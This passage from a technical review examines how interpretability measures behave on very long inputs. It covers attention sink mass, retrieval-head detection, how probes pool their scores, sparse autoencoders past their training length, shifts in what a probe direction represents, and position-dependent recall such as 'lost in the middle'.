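| Softmax | 0.316 / 0.126 | 74.9 / 73.4 | 32.0% / 26.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 0.261 / 0.103 | 36.2 / 34.0 | 28.1% / 31.8% |
| Hybrid | 0.183 / 0.075 | 97.9 / 97.7 | 6.0% / 7.3% |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 0.202 / 0.046 | 38.9 / 38.9 | 5.7% / 7.0% |

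As the causal mask implies, outlier size doesn't track the sink when the context grows. In the softmax model, sink mass fell by 60 percent between 96 and 768 tokens, while the largest activation fell by only 2 percent.

The evidence comparing architectures is much weaker. At 96 tokens, the gate lowered average sink mass by 0.055, much less than the variation across seeds in the softmax model, where sink mass ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive for these reasons. The gate halved the largest activation, but the pilot didn't test how a mostly closed gate affects sinks.

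The hybrids never learned the task. Their recall at 96 tokens was below blind guessing, so their recall by position is uninformative. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this failure to omitting the correction term from the linear layers. The hybrids' lower sink masses could reflect the failed training as well as the design, and they are averaged over two softmax layers instead of eight.

Even the softmax models barely retrieved anything. Their recall was at most 10 points above the 25 percent baseline at any length, with no clear trend. At 768 tokens, the ungated model's recall was 26.3 percent, with a spread of 8.6 points across seeds.

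Rizwan and colleagues report conflicting figures on whether a smaller sink brought more even recall. They conclude that it did not, because the gated model had the smaller sink but the stronger preference for recent evidence at 768 tokens. In the text, they describe its recall as rising from about 22 percent in the first tenth of the context to 50 percent in the last tenth. But in their table by quarters, its recall is 35.7 percent in the first quarter and 35.9 percent in the last, while the ungated model's rises from 20.6 to 35.8 percent. By that table, the gated model had both the smaller sink and the smaller recency gap.

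The researchers are most confident in an experiment that changed the training objective. They normally trained the softmax model to predict the next token at every position as well as the final answer. When they trained it only on the answer, sink mass fell from 0.316 to 0.049, with similar values for all three seeds, and recall hardly changed. They conclude that the objective creates the sink.

Another explanation is that most queries received no training signal. In the last layer, only the final query's output affected the loss, but sink mass is averaged over all 95 queries after the first. The measured average of 0.049 is close to the 0.044 that uniform attention would give at 96 tokens. Models trained without loss on early positions show similarly low sink ratios, and those measurements have the same weakness. Measuring the sink for the final query alone would be more informative.

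In a trial with one seed, sink mass also rose from 0.095 to 0.438 when the random share of the filler increased from 15 percent to 50 percent. This fits the idea that heads use a sink when the context contains little worth attending to. Rizwan and colleagues then chose the half-random filler because it brought sink mass closest to the published 46.7 percent. The similarity between their softmax model and Qiu and colleagues' much larger one therefore partly results from that choice.

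### Comparing sink mass across lengths

Rizwan and colleagues argue that the sink gets worse with length, even though sink mass falls. They compare sink mass with 1/T and find that the softmax model's ratio rises from 30 at 96 tokens to 97 at 768. The even average that matches their definition of sink mass is larger than 1/T. Written exactly, it is

$$\frac{H_T - 1}{T - 1}, \qquad H_T = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1T$$

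With this correction, the ratio rises from about 7 to 16. The error from using 1/T grows with length, from a factor of 4 at 96 tokens to a factor of 13 at a million tokens.

The corrected average still mixes early queries with late ones. Multiplying each sink mass by its number of queries gives a total, and subtracting the total for a shorter length leaves the contribution of the added queries. For the second half of the 768-token inputs, this gives

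$$\frac{767 \times 0.126 - 383 \times 0.183}{384} \approx 0.069$$

The same calculation for each doubling gives the following figures for the softmax model:

| Context length T | Sink mass | Ratio to 1/T | Ratio to the even average | First token's share for the added queries | Ratio to even attention for those queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.316 | 30 | 7 | – | – |
| 192 | 0.239 | 46 | 9 | 0.163 | 23 |
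| 384 | 0.183 | 70 | 13 | 0.127 | 35 |
| 768 | 0.126 | 97 | 16 | 0.069 | 38 |

The ratio in the last column rises by half between the added queries at 192 tokens and those at 384, but by less than a tenth at the next doubling. This suggests that the sink was no longer growing much relative to uniform attention. Once the sink's share is small, a fixed score margin gives a nearly constant ratio, so ordinary dilution could account for most of the change at the last doubling.

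The subtraction assumes that the first half of a long test input behaves like a complete shorter input, which is at best approximately true here. Appending text can't lower the largest activation in an input, yet the average maximum fell slightly from one length to the next, so the longer inputs were not extensions of the shorter ones. Each input also contains four key–value pairs regardless of length, so the pairs are sparser in longer inputs. SinkProbe records sink mass on only 16 sequences per length and seed. Computing the first token's share separately for each range of query positions would avoid the subtraction.

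Measures that count heads above a threshold also depend on length. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token's average share of attention exceeds 0.3. They found that the count tends to fall as inputs get longer, so they use 64-token inputs for their comparisons. At 64 tokens, 0.3 is about four times the average share the first token would get if attention were spread evenly. It is about 140 times that share at 4,096 tokens and 22,000 times at a million. The count can therefore fall because the test gets stricter, as well as because the heads change.

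### Sinks on later tokens

A measure of attention to the first token misses sinks elsewhere in the input. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink formed mainly on the second token. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink formed on that token.

Ordinary models also have sinks at later positions. Periods and newlines can develop the same outliers as the first token, which gives them nearly the same key. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues) describes another kind, found across 11 model families. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers turn certain tokens' hidden states toward the first token's. Tokens with larger resulting vectors draw more attention and remain sinks for more layers. These secondary sinks receive less attention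 than the first token usually does, and some last for only a few layers.

The first token's sink weakens in the middle layers, where secondary sinks appear. Barbero and colleagues found that fewer heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 had a first-token sink, and they suggest that a weak sink could indicate an active layer. But if part of the attention has moved to secondary sinks, some heads without a first-token sink may still be idle.

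Long inputs could make this problem worse. Suppose ten other tokens have nearly the same key as the first token and similarly small values. The first token then receives only about an eleventh of the attention that goes to sinks, even though the head still does almost nothing. If the number of such tokens grows with the text, first-token sink mass falls faster than dilution alone would predict. Attention entropy would also make the head look more active, because it rises when attention is spread over several tokens.

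Sliding-window layers create the opposite difficulty because most queries in a long input cannot attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues trained models with window attention and found that queries whose window included the first token used it as a sink. Later queries typically did not use the oldest token in their window instead, and small windows prevented sinks from forming. In a layer with a 1,024-token window, the first token's share of attention is zero for 99.9 percent of the queries in a million-token input. Averaging such layers with full-attention layers would make the sink look nearly absent even if the queries that could attend to the first token did so strongly.

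A measure based on the head's output would handle all these cases better. Multiplying each token's attention share by the length of its value vector shows how much that token can contribute. If the total is small, the head outputs almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

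## Retrieval heads, probes and sparse autoencoders on long inputs

Sink mass and outlier size need no fitting, so researchers can compute them directly at any context length. Retrieval-head analysis relies on a list of heads identified on earlier inputs, and probes and sparse autoencoders rely on weights fitted to earlier inputs. If those inputs were short, these tools can give wrong readings at a million tokens, even when the model itself works well there.

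### Finding the heads that copy

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of a planted fact's tokens that the head copies. Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families by planting each of three facts at ten depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head's final score is its average over the about 600 tests run on each model.

Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. With the highest-scoring heads disabled, the models also got worse at answering questions about recent news articles and at step-by-step reasoning. Questions that a model could answer directly from its own knowledge were hardly affected. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as idle heads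 do.

Wu and colleagues used correlations between heads' retrieval scores to show that context extension leaves the retrieval heads largely unchanged. They compared base models with their descendants, such as Llama-2-7B with a version trained further for a window of 80,000 tokens. Across all heads, the correlation was above 0.8 between base models and their descendants, and below 0.1 between models from different families.

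This result is hard to extend to a million tokens, partly because the score is averaged over 20 lengths. If those lengths are evenly spaced, four lie below 10,000 tokens. A head that copied perfectly at those four and never at the other 16 would average 0.2, twice the threshold for a retrieval head.

The other is that the score ignores dilution, because it depends only on which token receives the most attention. In the earlier example with a margin of 12, the evidence receives 98 percent of a head's attention at 4,096 tokens and 13 percent at 1,048,576. No other token receives more at either length, so the head gets the maximum score at both. But at the longer length the other 87 percent goes to irrelevant tokens, and the copied fact may be too weak for later layers to use.

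### Heads that the copying score misses

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* scores heads by how much attention the question pays to the relevant documents:

$$\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} A^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

Here q is the set of tokens in the question and D* is the set of tokens in the relevant documents. A head can score well without copying anything, so this measure can also detect heads that retrieve by meaning.

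On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods shared only 8 of their top 32 heads, although chance alone would give about one. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the copying heads were chosen using a needle test and the query-focused heads using 70 questions about chat histories. So when disabling a set of heads lowers recall, it shows that those heads matter, but other heads may matter more.

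The same work tested whether heads chosen at one input length still retrieve well at another. It ranked passages in inputs of 32K and 128K tokens by how much attention the chosen heads gave them. The second set of scores comes from LongMemEval, which tests the long-term memory of chat assistants.

| Heads used in Llama-3.1-8B | Passage ranking, 32K / 128K | LongMemEval recall, 32K / 128K |
|---|---|---|
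| All heads | 66.7 / 56.5 | 85.2 / 78.2 |
| Chosen on 32K inputs | 70.1 / 63.9 | 89.2 / 85.2 |
| Chosen on 128K inputs | 68.8 / 67.2 | 89.2 / 85.6 |

Heads chosen at 32K still beat the full set of heads at 128K, so a list of heads remains fairly useful when the input is four times longer. But in the ranking task, their score fell by 6.2 points from 32K to 128K, while the score of the heads chosen at 128K fell by only 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from choosing the heads at 32K instead of 128K.

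Dilution is one possible explanation. Suppose one head gives the evidence a margin of 12 and another gives it a margin of 16. At 4,096 tokens, the first head gives the evidence 98 percent of its attention and the second gives it over 99.9 percent, a difference so small that noise in the detection data could easily put the heads in the wrong order. At 1,048,576 tokens, the shares are 13 percent and 89 percent.

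The text used for detection matters too. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* cites evidence from *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) that heads found by copying transfer poorly from one domain to another. The earlier paper compares the retrieval scores of heads on real tasks with their scores on synthetic versions, and extends the detection method to questions that require several facts. In the query-focused work, however, changing the score mattered more than changing the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, switching from the copying score to the attention score on the same needle test raised the passage-ranking score from 43.4 to 46.8, and using real questions raised it further only to 47.5.

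In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) identified retrieval heads on inputs of at most 5,000 tokens, disabled them, and collected the damaged model's worse answers. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, yet Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128K tokens. When the rejected answers came from a model with the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads disabled, the score rose to 47.2, so about two thirds of the gain depended on choosing the right heads.

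This is good evidence that heads found at 5,000 tokens also matter at 128K in that model. But the training didn't make the model more resistant to length. Its score fell by 9.6 points between 8K and 128K before training and by 9.5 points after. In Qwen3-8B, the method raised the 128K score by only 0.9 points, and a control that disabled heads entirely at random did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute the smaller gain to Qwen3's retrieval scores, which are less concentrated in a few heads. In such a model, a short list of heads describes retrieval poorly at any length.

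### Finding one entity among many

A needle test usually contains one fact that could answer the question, while most long documents contain many similar facts. In those documents, the model has to keep track of which name goes with which object, a task researchers call binding.

Earlier work on binding, mostly with two or three pairs, found that models use position. Given a list of people and the foods they love, the model determines which clause contains the person in the question, say the second, and retrieves the food from that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this holds for up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine position with two other mechanisms.

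In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the clause that contains the name in the question, while in the reflexive mechanism it follows a pointer that originates from the answer word and leads back to it. Models need the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because that word comes later. A model asked who loves tea therefore can't search for a name whose hidden state contains "tea". It must first fetch a pointer to "Tim" from "tea" and then follow it.

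Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching to tell the mechanisms apart. They built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would produce a different answer, copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into the other, and recorded which answer the model gave. With 20 groups, position determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one indicated by position, which suggests that the model's position information was only approximate there. The pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

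They also fitted a formula that predicts the model's answer from the three mechanisms together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored about 0.44, worse than assigning equal probability to every group. The position-only account therefore described two or three pairs well but failed at 20, even though the prompts were still short.

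The balance between mechanisms can change with input length even when the number of facts stays the same. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups, the three-part account still described the model well at first. As the filler increased, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied somewhat more on position. But at 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, so the model was relying on a signal that no longer worked for much of the text. This result comes from one small model and one task, at a hundredth of a million tokens, so it isn't enough to predict how a model trained on million-token sequences will behave.

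Binding errors also make retrieval scores harder to interpret. If the model mistakes one clause for its neighbour, a retrieval head may copy the wrong entity. The copying score counts only tokens from the correct fact, so it falls even though the head still copies accurately and the error arose elsewhere.

### What would show that the same heads work at a million tokens

The most direct test would be to disable the heads found on short inputs during a million-token run. The model has to answer most of the questions correctly with those heads intact, or recall can't fall much. The same test should be run with random heads from the same layers, and on a control task that needs no retrieval, such as predicting ordinary text. If recall fell but performance on the control task did not, that would show that the heads found on short inputs still contribute to recall.

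To find out whether the retrieval heads detected on short inputs are the only ones retrieving information at a million tokens, researchers would have to detect heads again at that length and compare the two lists. The lists will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed. When *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* repeated its detection with separate samples of 128 questions from the same source, 50 to 57 of the top 64 heads were the same. An overlap of about 50 between the short-input and million-token lists would therefore be no evidence of change, but an overlap of 20 would be. Researchers could then disable only the heads that are new on the million-token list to test whether they have taken over part of the retrieval.

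The runs should record the share of attention the evidence receives as well as whether it ranks first, because the share can fall sharply while the rank stays the same. They should also vary the number of similar facts separately from the length, so that binding errors aren't mistaken for retrieval-head failures. Repeating all 600 tests may be unnecessary, since Wu and colleagues found that average scores settled after a few samples. In a hybrid such as Kimi K3, linear layers may also carry facts forward. Recall that survives with all retrieval heads disabled would suggest that they do.

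### Probes and the pooling problem

Unlike retrieval heads, probes usually need a pooling rule, which combines the scores they give each token's hidden state into one prediction for the whole input. The choice of rule can determine how a probe behaves on long inputs, even if the hidden states are the same as in training.

Under a maximum rule, the probe raises an alarm if any token scores above a threshold. If an ordinary token does so with probability p, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

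$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

If a probe flags an input whenever any token triggers it, and each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the probe would look nearly perfect in short tests. It would flag only 0.4 percent of harmless inputs at 4,096 tokens, but 65 percent at 1,048,576 tokens.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem but dilutes a short signal. Suppose ordinary tokens score zero on average with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 tokens that the probe should detect score 5 on average. They add 500 to the total at any length. The random variation in the total grows with the square root of T, from 64 at 4,096 tokens to 1,024 at 1,048,576. The signal therefore stands far above the noise in the short input and disappears into it in the long one:

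| Context length T | Maximum rule: chance of a false alarm | Average rule: signal in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.4% | 7.8 |
| 131,072 | 12% | 1.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 65% | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold can fix the maximum rule. Bringing false alarms at a million tokens back to 0.4 percent means cutting the rate per token by a factor of 256. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold only has to rise by about one standard deviation, from 4.8 to 5.8. The probe then misses signals that would have cleared the old threshold by less than one standard deviation. No threshold can fix the average rule, because the signal is already too small to distinguish from the noise.

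Real tokens aren't independent, and this can help or hurt. If false alarms come in runs of 100 tokens, a million-token input contains far fewer separate chances for one. At the same per-token rate, the chance of an alarm under the maximum rule falls from 65 to about 1 percent. But one confusing topic that fills a whole document can trigger the probe repeatedly. The independent case helps show how strongly length matters, though the actual rate has to be measured on long inputs.

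Some rules fall between the two extremes. An attention probe computes a weighted average with learned token weights. Because these weights form a softmax over all tokens, dilution affects the probe just as it affects an attention head. Another rule averages scores within a short sliding window and takes the highest average. In the example, a ten-token window reduces the random variation from 1 to about 0.3. The highest of a million ordinary windows would score below 2, while a window inside the signal would score about 5. This works because the signal is longer than the window. A signal only one or two tokens long would lose most of its strength in the average.

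Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared training on long inputs with redesigning the probe. An attention probe trained on inputs of up to a million tokens had a test error of 2.38 percent, but training it took 22 times the resources of training on short inputs, partly because the recorded activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A redesigned probe, found by an automated search and trained only on short inputs, had a test error of 2.53 percent.

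The small difference suggests that much of the length problem comes from how a probe combines its scores, and that the model's hidden states remain readable. But the test error is a weighted average of false alarms and misses over several sets of inputs, some of them short. Two probes with similar averages can still differ on the longest inputs, so anyone who relies on a probe at a million tokens needs both its false alarm rate and its miss rate at that length.

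### Sparse autoencoders beyond their training length

A sparse autoencoder tries to describe everything in a hidden state at once. It takes a hidden state x, computes a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce

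$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In a good autoencoder, typically 10 to 60 of the many thousands of features are active for a given token. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a hidden state by measuring its squared error, or by putting it into the model in place of the original and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Even a reconstruction that looks good by the usual standards can reduce a model's predictions to the level of a much smaller model.

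Both checks show a sharp failure in one public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which has a 1,024-token window. These autoencoders were trained on 128-token passages. On longer passages of similar web text, their reconstruction error and number of active features stay normal up to about position 128 and then rise steeply. The model's predictions from the rebuilt states get worse at the same positions. Early layers degrade most, while some later layers do not degrade until about position 200. The overall size of the hidden states hardly changes with position, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

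Part of the cause may be specific to GPT-2, which adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. An autoencoder trained on 128-token inputs has had no training on the vectors for later positions. This explains the failure well at the input to the first layer, where the hidden state is just the sum of the token and position vectors. In later layers, the position vectors make up only a small part of the hidden state, so they are less likely to be the whole cause. Models with rotary encoding or no position encoding add no such vectors, so their autoencoders could do better past the training length. But the information that attention gathers from a longer text might still cause errors.

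Sparse autoencoders can be used on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. OpenAI trained its autoencoders for GPT-4 on contexts of 64 tokens, and a million-token input is about 16,000 times as long. An error averaged over short test passages covers only the first few positions of such an input, so it is more useful to measure the error at each position, from the training length up to the longest input of interest.

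Training sparse autoencoders on longer contexts should help, but the same number of tokens would cover less varied text. A billion training tokens cover nearly 8 million passages of 128 tokens, but only about a thousand inputs of a million tokens. Features for rare subjects could have too few examples to learn from. Sampling a few positions from each of many long inputs would restore the variety, but the language model would still have to process every token before the sampled ones.

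### When a direction changes its meaning

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the hidden state accurately even after the model has started to use a feature's direction for something else, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the feature's label still fits. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found such changes with probes for factual truth in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

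They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, taken at the word "Yes" or "No" after a question. The probe learned to tell true answers from false ones. If φ is the probe's score, the margin over a set of questions is

$$\sum_i \left[\varphi(q_i, a_i^+) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers look more true to the probe than the true ones.

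Three short exchanges, in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers, reversed the output of the first version of the probe. The probe might have learned which answer the model is expected to give, which in ordinary use is nearly always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would track the true answer in both settings.

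Even this sturdier probe reversed during longer conversations. In one replayed conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78 percent to zero on chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

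Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, without changing what it knows. Their best evidence is a scripted debate in which two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The margin swings back and forth as the speaker changes, which would be odd if the conversation had changed a lasting belief. Science fiction stories on related subjects had much less effect than conversations. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models may underestimate the problem in large ones.

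Validating a probe on long inputs requires testing it with questions about the subject of the context itself. Inserting general questions with known answers late in the context would have missed the failure in these experiments, because the probe kept its margin on those questions while its scores reversed on questions about the context's subject. Changing the threshold would not correct the reversed order.

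The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, because naming a feature means assuming that its meaning stays fixed throughout a text. Lampinen and colleagues make this point and credit Lubana and colleagues (2025) with a similar argument. Their experiments used fitted probes rather than sparse autoencoders, on only a small number of conversations. They also read the hidden states after the answer was in the text, so these results don't show whether the reversed direction caused the model's answers. In separate experiments, they pushed hidden states along a direction before the model answered, and the same push sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

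None of this shows that length alone changes a direction's meaning. Three exchanges about opposite day were enough to change it, whereas a science fiction story that the researchers had requested at ten pages had almost no effect. A million-token context leaves more room for roles and claims that could change it. To separate length from content, researchers could replay the same conversation after 1,000 tokens of unrelated text and again after 900,000, and compare the margins.

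## Recall by position in the context

The curve of recall by position can change shape as the context grows, even though measuring it doesn't depend on heads or probes that researchers found on shorter inputs. The best-known version of the curve comes from inputs of a few thousand tokens.

### The U-shaped curve

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others for their relevance to the question. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage. They tested MPT-30B-Instruct, LongChat-13B and two versions each of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, whose context windows ranged from 4K to 100K tokens.

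Accuracy was usually highest when the answer came near the start or end of the context, and lowest in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy at the worst position fell below 56.1 percent, its score with no passages.

In a simpler task, models had to find the value for one key in a list of 75, 140 or 300 random key–value pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position, but it made no errors when the key also appeared before the list. This may be because the causal mask prevents the pairs from attending to a key that appears only after them. In the question-answering task, repeating the question before the Wikipedia passages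 hardly changed how accuracy varied with position, so the benefit depends on the task.

### Explanations and their predictions for longer inputs

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before any training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. An early token can reach the last one along many paths, because later tokens absorb its information and pass it on through the layers. The last token also keeps its own information through the residual stream. For a model with H layers, the influence on the final hidden state of a token at depth x is

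$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

where α is the weight of the attention output relative to the residual stream, and δ is a spike at the last token.

With 24 layers and an α of 0.1, the spike holds 8 percent of all influence. On a scale where an even spread would give 1 everywhere, the rest has a density of 7.4 at depth 0.01, 1.8 at 0.1, 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.21 just before the last token, so the lowest point is near the end of the context, not in the middle. The formula therefore can't explain why models recall evidence from the last tenth of a context so well. Chowdhury found high influence across the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens in a trained Qwen2-0.5B, so training must produce that part of the curve.

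The formula depends only on relative depth, so the curve should keep its shape at any length. Individual tokens still lose influence as the context grows. In the example, the last token has about 350 times the influence of a middle token in a context of 2,048 tokens, and about 180,000 times in a context of 1,048,576.

Chowdhury checked the theory only at 2,048 tokens. The predicted ranking of positions almost perfectly matched the ranking in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, with or without rotary encoding. After training, the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Influence here means how strongly a small change in the input changes the final hidden state, and Chowdhury does not claim that it measures retrieval accuracy. Liu and colleagues' results also show that architecture alone doesn't determine which positions a model favours. Llama-2-7B favoured only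 recent evidence, while the 13B and 70B models, which have the same mask and residual connections, showed the U-shaped curve.

In another paper with the main title *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute the U-shaped curve to what models are trained to recall. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models trained on whole lists recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first items, while models trained on the last few items recalled the latest ones best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed the U-shaped curve.

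If this explanation is right, recall at long distances depends on how often training required it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) supports this. It reports that further training Mistral-7B on questions about short segments placed anywhere in contexts of 4K to 32K tokens greatly reduced the loss of recall in the middle. A model could then recall equally well from every position in a million-token context if its training included enough such questions at that length.

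Attention sinks may contribute to the advantage of early evidence. Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout to whole attention layers that contained strong first-token sinks. Recall on the whole-list task fell, most for the first item, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped recall curve. Recall of the last few items hardly changed. Disrupting a whole layer also disrupts the layer's other functions, but disrupting attention at other positions did only local harm. If early recall relies on the sink, dilution should weaken that recall in longer contexts.

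Another common explanation is that rotary encoding favours nearby tokens. Recall would depend on the distance in tokens, and the favoured region would be a smaller part of a longer context. For example, the last 10,000 tokens are most of a 16K context but 1 percent of a million-token one. Chowdhury's comparison with and without rotary encoding doesn't rule out this explanation, because it used untrained weights. Testing Kimi K3, which has no position encoding, would be better.

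Liu and colleagues' results for Flan-UL2 suggest that training length is a further cause. The model reads its input with an encoder, which has no causal mask. On inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy curve became U-shaped. A model with no causal mask over the passages can therefore still be less accurate when the relevant information is in the middle, once the input exceeds the lengths it was trained on.

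The explanations make different predictions for a longer input:

| Explanation | What recall should depend on | Expected change in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask and residual connections | Relative depth | None |
| Mixed demands in training | How often training required recall from that distance | Depends on the training data |
| Rotary encoding | Distance in tokens from the question | High recall covers a smaller share of the context |
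| Attention sinks | Strength of the sink | The early advantage weakens |
| Training length | Whether the distance occurred in training | Recall worsens beyond the trained distances |

Researchers can separate the effect of relative depth from that of distance by placing the same fact 100,000 tokens before the question in contexts of 200,000 and one million tokens. The distance stays the same while the relative depth rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The longer context also adds competing tokens, which could explain a fall in recall, but an improvement would suggest that depth matters.

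### Input length as a share of the window

Later studies had conflicting results on whether the U-shape existed. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) noticed that the studies finding it had used at most about 6,000 tokens, while one using about 100,000 had not confirmed it. They suspected that how full the context window was mattered more than the number of tokens.

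One study tested six models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and context windows of 8K, 32K or 128K tokens, at seven input lengths from 6 to 100 percent of each window. The evidence was a short passage placed at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. Each of four datasets had 100 such passages with two true-or-false questions each, one about a stated fact and one that required combining facts.

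The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for evidence at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for evidence at the end held up. When the window was full, models tended to do best with evidence at the end and worst with evidence at the start. Veseli and colleagues found a similar shift when models answered factual questions from Wikipedia pages.

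Token count alone can't explain this pattern. Half the context window is about 4,000 tokens for Llama-3-70B and about 64,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. Both models have the same number of parameters, but the start of the context lost its advantage at very different lengths.

Two models can therefore show opposite curves on the same 100,000-token input, which fills 78 percent of a 128K window but only 10 percent of a million-token window. If both follow Veseli and colleagues' pattern, the model with the smaller window recalls evidence at the start worse than evidence in the middle, and the model with the larger window recalls it better. A test at 128K covers only about an eighth of a million-token window, so it could show a strong advantage for early evidence that disappears somewhere above 500,000 tokens.

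This is an extrapolation, because none of the six models had a window above 128K. Results from *HELMET* (2024), which reach the same length and place evidence at six depths, mostly agree with it. Models generally recalled evidence near the end of the input best, and on long inputs they often recalled evidence in the middle better than evidence at the start. Llama-3 and Llama-3.2 still tended to favour the beginning.

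The older GPT-3.5-Turbo results fit the later pattern less well. Liu and colleagues found nearly identical curves for the 4K and 16K versions on the same inputs. Their 30-passage inputs apparently did not fit in the 4K window, so 20 passages probably filled about two thirds of it, but only about a sixth of the 16K window. If the later pattern held, the 4K version should have shown less advantage for early evidence. Perhaps OpenAI trained the two versions similarly, in which case input length should not have been compared with the size of the offered window.

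Training length may help explain how recall varies with position. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped recall curve comes from the short sequences that dominate pretraining. Even in long sequences, few pairs of tokens are separated by close to the full training length. When the window is nearly full, a model answering a question at the end must use evidence at the start across one of these rare distances. Two models with million-token windows could therefore show different curves if one had more training on questions about distant text.

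### Reasoning errors and retrieval errors

The questions that required combining facts showed almost the same position curves as the simpler ones, with accuracy about 10 points lower. Veseli and colleagues conclude that most of the position bias in reasoning comes from retrieval. Depending on the model, reasoning answers were correct in 72 to 82 percent of cases when the model had answered the related simple question correctly, and in 35 to 52 percent when it had not. Among cases with a correct simple answer, the position curves for reasoning were much flatter, and almost flat for some models.

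Part of this link may come from the test design, because both questions in a pair had the same correct answer, either true or false. A model that answers "false" whenever it can't find the evidence would get both questions right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half, even if finding the fact had no effect on its reasoning. With independent guessing, accuracy on the reasoning question after a retrieval error would be about 50 percent. Four of the six models scored between 35 and 42 percent, which suggests shared errors of this kind. Using pairs with different correct answers would remove the problem.

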